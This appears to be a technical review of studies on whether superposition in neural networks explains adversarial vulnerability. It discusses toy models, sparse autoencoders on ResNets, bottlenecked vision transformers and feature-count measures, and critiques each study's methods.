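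They trained 30 models on data in which each feature is active with a probability between 0.1 and 1. The attack adds a little noise to avoid gradient masking, then takes one gradient step 10% as long as the average input. Sparser data led to more features per dimension and greater vulnerability, except for a dip where the model switches to antipodal pairs. With the attack Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

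Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs on which the models are tested. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because sparse inputs leave more ReLUs inactive, and inactive ReLUs block small perturbations. Their second experiment avoids the problem by allowing comparisons at equal sparsity. They trained new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and features per dimension. In the models they compare in detail, the mean interference between features was about half as large with adversarial training as in the standard model.

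Interference may be lower simply because the model represents fewer features. An ignored feature has a column close to zero, so it overlaps very little with other features. If adversarial training cut the number of represented features from 100 to 70, the average over all pairs would fall by about half even if the remaining 70 overlapped as before. The arrangement of the remaining features does look very similar before and after adversarial training. Shorter columns would also lower both measures without removing any feature.

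Adversarially trained models were often more robust than standard models with the same number of features per dimension. Superposition, as measured here, therefore doesn't explain all of the gain in robustness, even in the toy model. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

### Sparse autoencoders on ImageNet networks

The features of a real network are unknown, so researchers cannot count them from the weights. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They applied autoencoders with 8, 16 or 32 active directions to pretrained ImageNet ResNet-18 networks with ℓ2 training budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. For the same number of active directions, the reconstruction error was lower for the more robust networks.

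They take this as evidence of less superposition, since an autoencoder has more difficulty when a layer contains more features, when more of them are active at once, or when they overlap more. They write that they have no other hypothesis for what could lower the error.

Redundant activations are one such change. Two layers of 512 neurons can give very different autoencoder errors even if neither has any superposition. In the first, every neuron has its own feature and a typical image activates 100 of them, so an autoencoder limited to 32 directions has to leave most of them out. In the second, the neurons form 16 groups of identical copies, so 16 directions reproduce the activations for every image perfectly. Carletti and colleagues found that feature maps become more redundant as the training budget rises, including in ImageNet ResNets, so adversarial training could lower the error in this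 way.

How much of the effect redundancy explains is uncertain. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations before training the autoencoders. If they did so separately for each channel, maps that resemble each other only because both are positive nearly everywhere would no longer count as similar. Principal component analysis could help settle this. It finds the perpendicular directions that capture the most variance, so it never uses more directions than the layer has neurons. If the activations of adversarially trained networks were also easier to reconstruct from a fixed number of principal components, the lower autoencoder error would be weak evidence about superposition.

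Gorton and Lewis also describe the networks inconsistently. They call them ResNet-18s, but the widths they give for the four stages (256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels) are those of a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. Either the widths are wrong or the experiment used a different network. The trend across training budgets doesn't depend on which is true, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to know.

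Gorton and Lewis also counted the dictionary features that clean and attacked images activate. In the network's last stage, the average rises from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, as expected if the attack works through many small overlaps. But it rises only to 128 under the single-step fast gradient sign method. Attacked images also produce activations unlike those an autoencoder normally trains on, and unfamiliar activations may need more features whatever their cause. Random noise that changes the activations by the same amount would be a useful control.

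### Removing the overlap

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) changes superposition directly by narrowing the layer just before the class scores. None of the ImageNet experiments does this. In the paper's synthetic task, the input contains separate pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions, h = W_e x, and computes the score of class c as w_c·h. If m is smaller than k, the class directions w_c must overlap.

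For an attack that raises the score of class t relative to class s, they derive the best perturbation of a given Euclidean length:

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

Suppose three classes share two dimensions and the network writes and reads each class along a single direction. Class 1 points along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 moves the activations along (−1, 1). If class 3 points along (1, 1)/√2, the attack does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 points along (1, −1)/√2, the attack lowers its evidence by 1.41 for every unit by which it changes the evidence for the other two. The largest change is then to class 3, which is neither the source nor the target of the attack, so a person looking at the perturbation would see no reason for it.

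In the linear model, perturbations found by PGD match the formula closely, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. This is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, which PGD would follow in any linear network. The tests that remove the overlap are more informative. With m equal to k, the network learned perpendicular class directions, and none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. An attempt counted as successful only if the prediction changed while the correct answer, recomputed from the perturbed input, stayed the same.

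The table gives robust accuracy in percent as the number of classes per dimension rises.

| Width of the compressed layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, since the largest and second-largest totals move closer together. But the two rows show that this isn't the whole explanation, because ten classes in five dimensions give 87.2%, while eight classes in two dimensions give only 11.1%.

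Superposition could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When the inputs for different classes were uncorrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With strongly correlated inputs, the arrangements were nearly the same, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then put the same kind of bottleneck into vision transformers. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. Overlap is the average absolute cosine between the weight vectors of two classes, and the attack is PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

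| Bottleneck width | Overlap between classes | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

The overlap affects the form of the attack. In the narrowest network, the weight vectors alone predict how a perturbation shifts the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. At a width of 10, the correlation is 0.16. Much of this follows from the geometry, because a change that raises one class's score also raises the scores of classes whose weights point the same way.

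Overlap between the classes has almost no effect on how often the attack succeeds. Reducing it fivefold raises accuracy under attack by 2.3 points, while clean accuracy rises by 31.5 points. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images falls along with clean accuracy, but the values in the last column barely change. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability does not come from reduced capacity. But it is equally evidence against overlap between the classes as the main cause in these networks. Superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment left unchanged, could still be responsible. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

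### Counting effective features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it in every network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction with a measure that does not require knowing the true features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and compute p_i, the share of the total activation that belongs to dictionary feature i. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

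$$F=e^{H(p)}\qquad\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6, so rarely used features count for less. The measure of superposition is ψ = F/N, where N is the number of neurons. A value above 1 means the layer holds more effective features than neurons.

They tested the measure on 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 hidden units. When computed from the true weights, both the entropy measure and the sum of squared weights correlated with the visible overlaps at r = 0.99. When computed from a sparse autoencoder, the entropy measure still correlated at 0.94, but the sum of squared weights gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 when the correct range was 1 to 4.

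Bereska and colleagues then trained networks against PGD with several perturbation budgets and compared F with its value in the corresponding standard network.

| Networks | Change in effective features with adversarial training |
|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two classes | Rise, up to twice the standard value |
| The same datasets, three classes | Often a rise at a budget of 0.1, then a fall at 0.3 |
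| The same datasets, ten classes | Fall of up to 60%, mainly in early layers |
| One hidden layer, 8 units or filters, MNIST | Fall, whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 units or 64 filters, MNIST | Rise, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Fall of up to 50% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | Rise, up to four times the standard value |

The rise in the deep layers of ResNet-18 disappears when the network has a quarter of its usual width. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add defensive features, while networks with too little capacity for their task lose features. Their statistical tests support both trends, though the trend with width in ResNet-18 is based on only four widths. There are also exceptions, such as fully connected networks that have fewer features for two classes than for three.

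The regressions relate the number of features to the training budget, not to measured robust accuracy. This matters most for the smallest networks, because a network with eight hidden units may fail to learn ten digits when trained against a strong attack, and a network that has learned little would also have few features.

### How the measures can disagree

For ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis report less superposition after adversarial training, while Bereska and colleagues report a larger number of effective features in the deep layers. Both results could be correct, because the networks were trained on different tasks. Separating the 1,000 classes of ImageNet is much harder for a ResNet-18 than separating the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so Bereska and colleagues' account implies fewer features on ImageNet. Applying both measures to both sets of networks would show whether the task explains the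 difference.

The two measures also differ because reconstruction error depends mainly on how many directions each image needs, while F depends on how evenly the network uses its features over the whole dataset. If every image activates exactly one of 100 equally common features, F is 100, and an autoencoder limited to one direction per image makes no error. If instead every image activates the same ten features with independently varying strengths, F is about 10, but the same autoencoder makes a large error. Adversarial training could therefore raise F and lower the reconstruction error in the same layer.

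A rise in F is not necessarily a rise in superposition, even by Bereska and colleagues' definition. If a layer of 512 neurons goes from 100 effective features to 200, ψ rises from about 0.2 to 0.4, but the layer can still keep all its features perpendicular. Such a case would not contradict the claim that superposition causes vulnerability. Because Bereska and colleagues give their results as ratios to the standard network, readers would need the values of ψ to tell which rises go beyond 1.

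The scale of the activations is another possible source of error. The autoencoders of Bereska and colleagues minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty on the total activation. Doubling all the activations multiplies the error by four but the penalty only by two, which has the same effect as halving the penalty. In their tests with a weak penalty, the feature count kept growing with the size of the dictionary because the autoencoder split single features into several. If adversarial training makes a layer's activations larger, F could rise for this reason alone. Gorton and Lewis avoided this problem by standardising the activations of each network, but Bereska and colleagues do not describe doing so.

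### Which features does adversarial training drop?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. On this account, the network then needs less superposition because it has fewer features to represent.

The experiments use the toy model of Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features, 20 hidden units and the same mix of clean and attacked inputs. A feature counts as dropped if its column in W is shorter than 0.01. In the first experiment, all features have the same distribution, and adversarially trained models drop more of them than standard models at each of four sparsity levels from 0.78 to 0.90. Elimadi chose this range because the difference is consistent there. The result doesn't support the proposed mechanism, though, because no feature in these data is more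 fragile than any other before training. Something other than initial differences in fragility must cause the adversarially trained models to represent fewer features.

In the second experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 features, designated robust, by 6.0 and the other 70, designated non-robust, by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level. The standard model dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels, so low amplitude alone does not explain why the adversarially trained model dropped them.

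The amplitudes still determine much of the outcome. At a sparsity of 0.9, the code that generates the data gives active features a strength of about 5.7 if they are robust and 0.19 if they are not. The attack budget is 10% of the average input length, which depends almost entirely on the robust features. About three of these are active at a time, so the budget is roughly 0.9. The seven or so active non-robust features have a combined length of only about 0.5, so the attacker can erase all of them at once. Using the whole budget on a single robust feature changes it by about a sixth.

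The model can also ignore the small features with little increase in loss, because the loss depends on squared errors and all 70 together contribute only about 0.26% of the expected squared input. Non-robust features in photographs, by contrast, can noticeably improve clean accuracy. A more demanding test would bring the two amplitudes closer together, or use the importance weights of the original toy model to make errors in the small features add more to the loss. With amplitudes of 6.0 and 0.2, a weight of 900 on each small feature would make it as important as a large one. Elimadi acknowledges that the setting only approximates non-robust features in classification and that the models can be sensitive to the ratio of the amplitudes.

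Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfere more with others than the retained ones do, but the published formula does not measure this. It computes the interference matrix as WWᵀ, which compares the 20 hidden units. Measuring overlaps between the 100 features would require WᵀW. The formula may be a misprint, since a matrix with 20 rows could not be sorted into 100 retained and dropped features.

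Even with the correct matrix, the comparison has a problem because Elimadi normalises W before computing the overlaps. If this gives every column a length of 1, a dropped feature with an original length of 0.009 counts as much as a retained one, although it barely affects the network. The retained features have a total interference close to −1, which Elimadi attributes to antipodal pairs. Three directions at 120 degrees to one another give the same total, since each has an overlap of −0.5 with each of the other two.

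Adversarial training seems to remove fragile features less completely in real networks than in this toy model, since Carletti and colleagues brought some of them back into use by retraining only the last layer.
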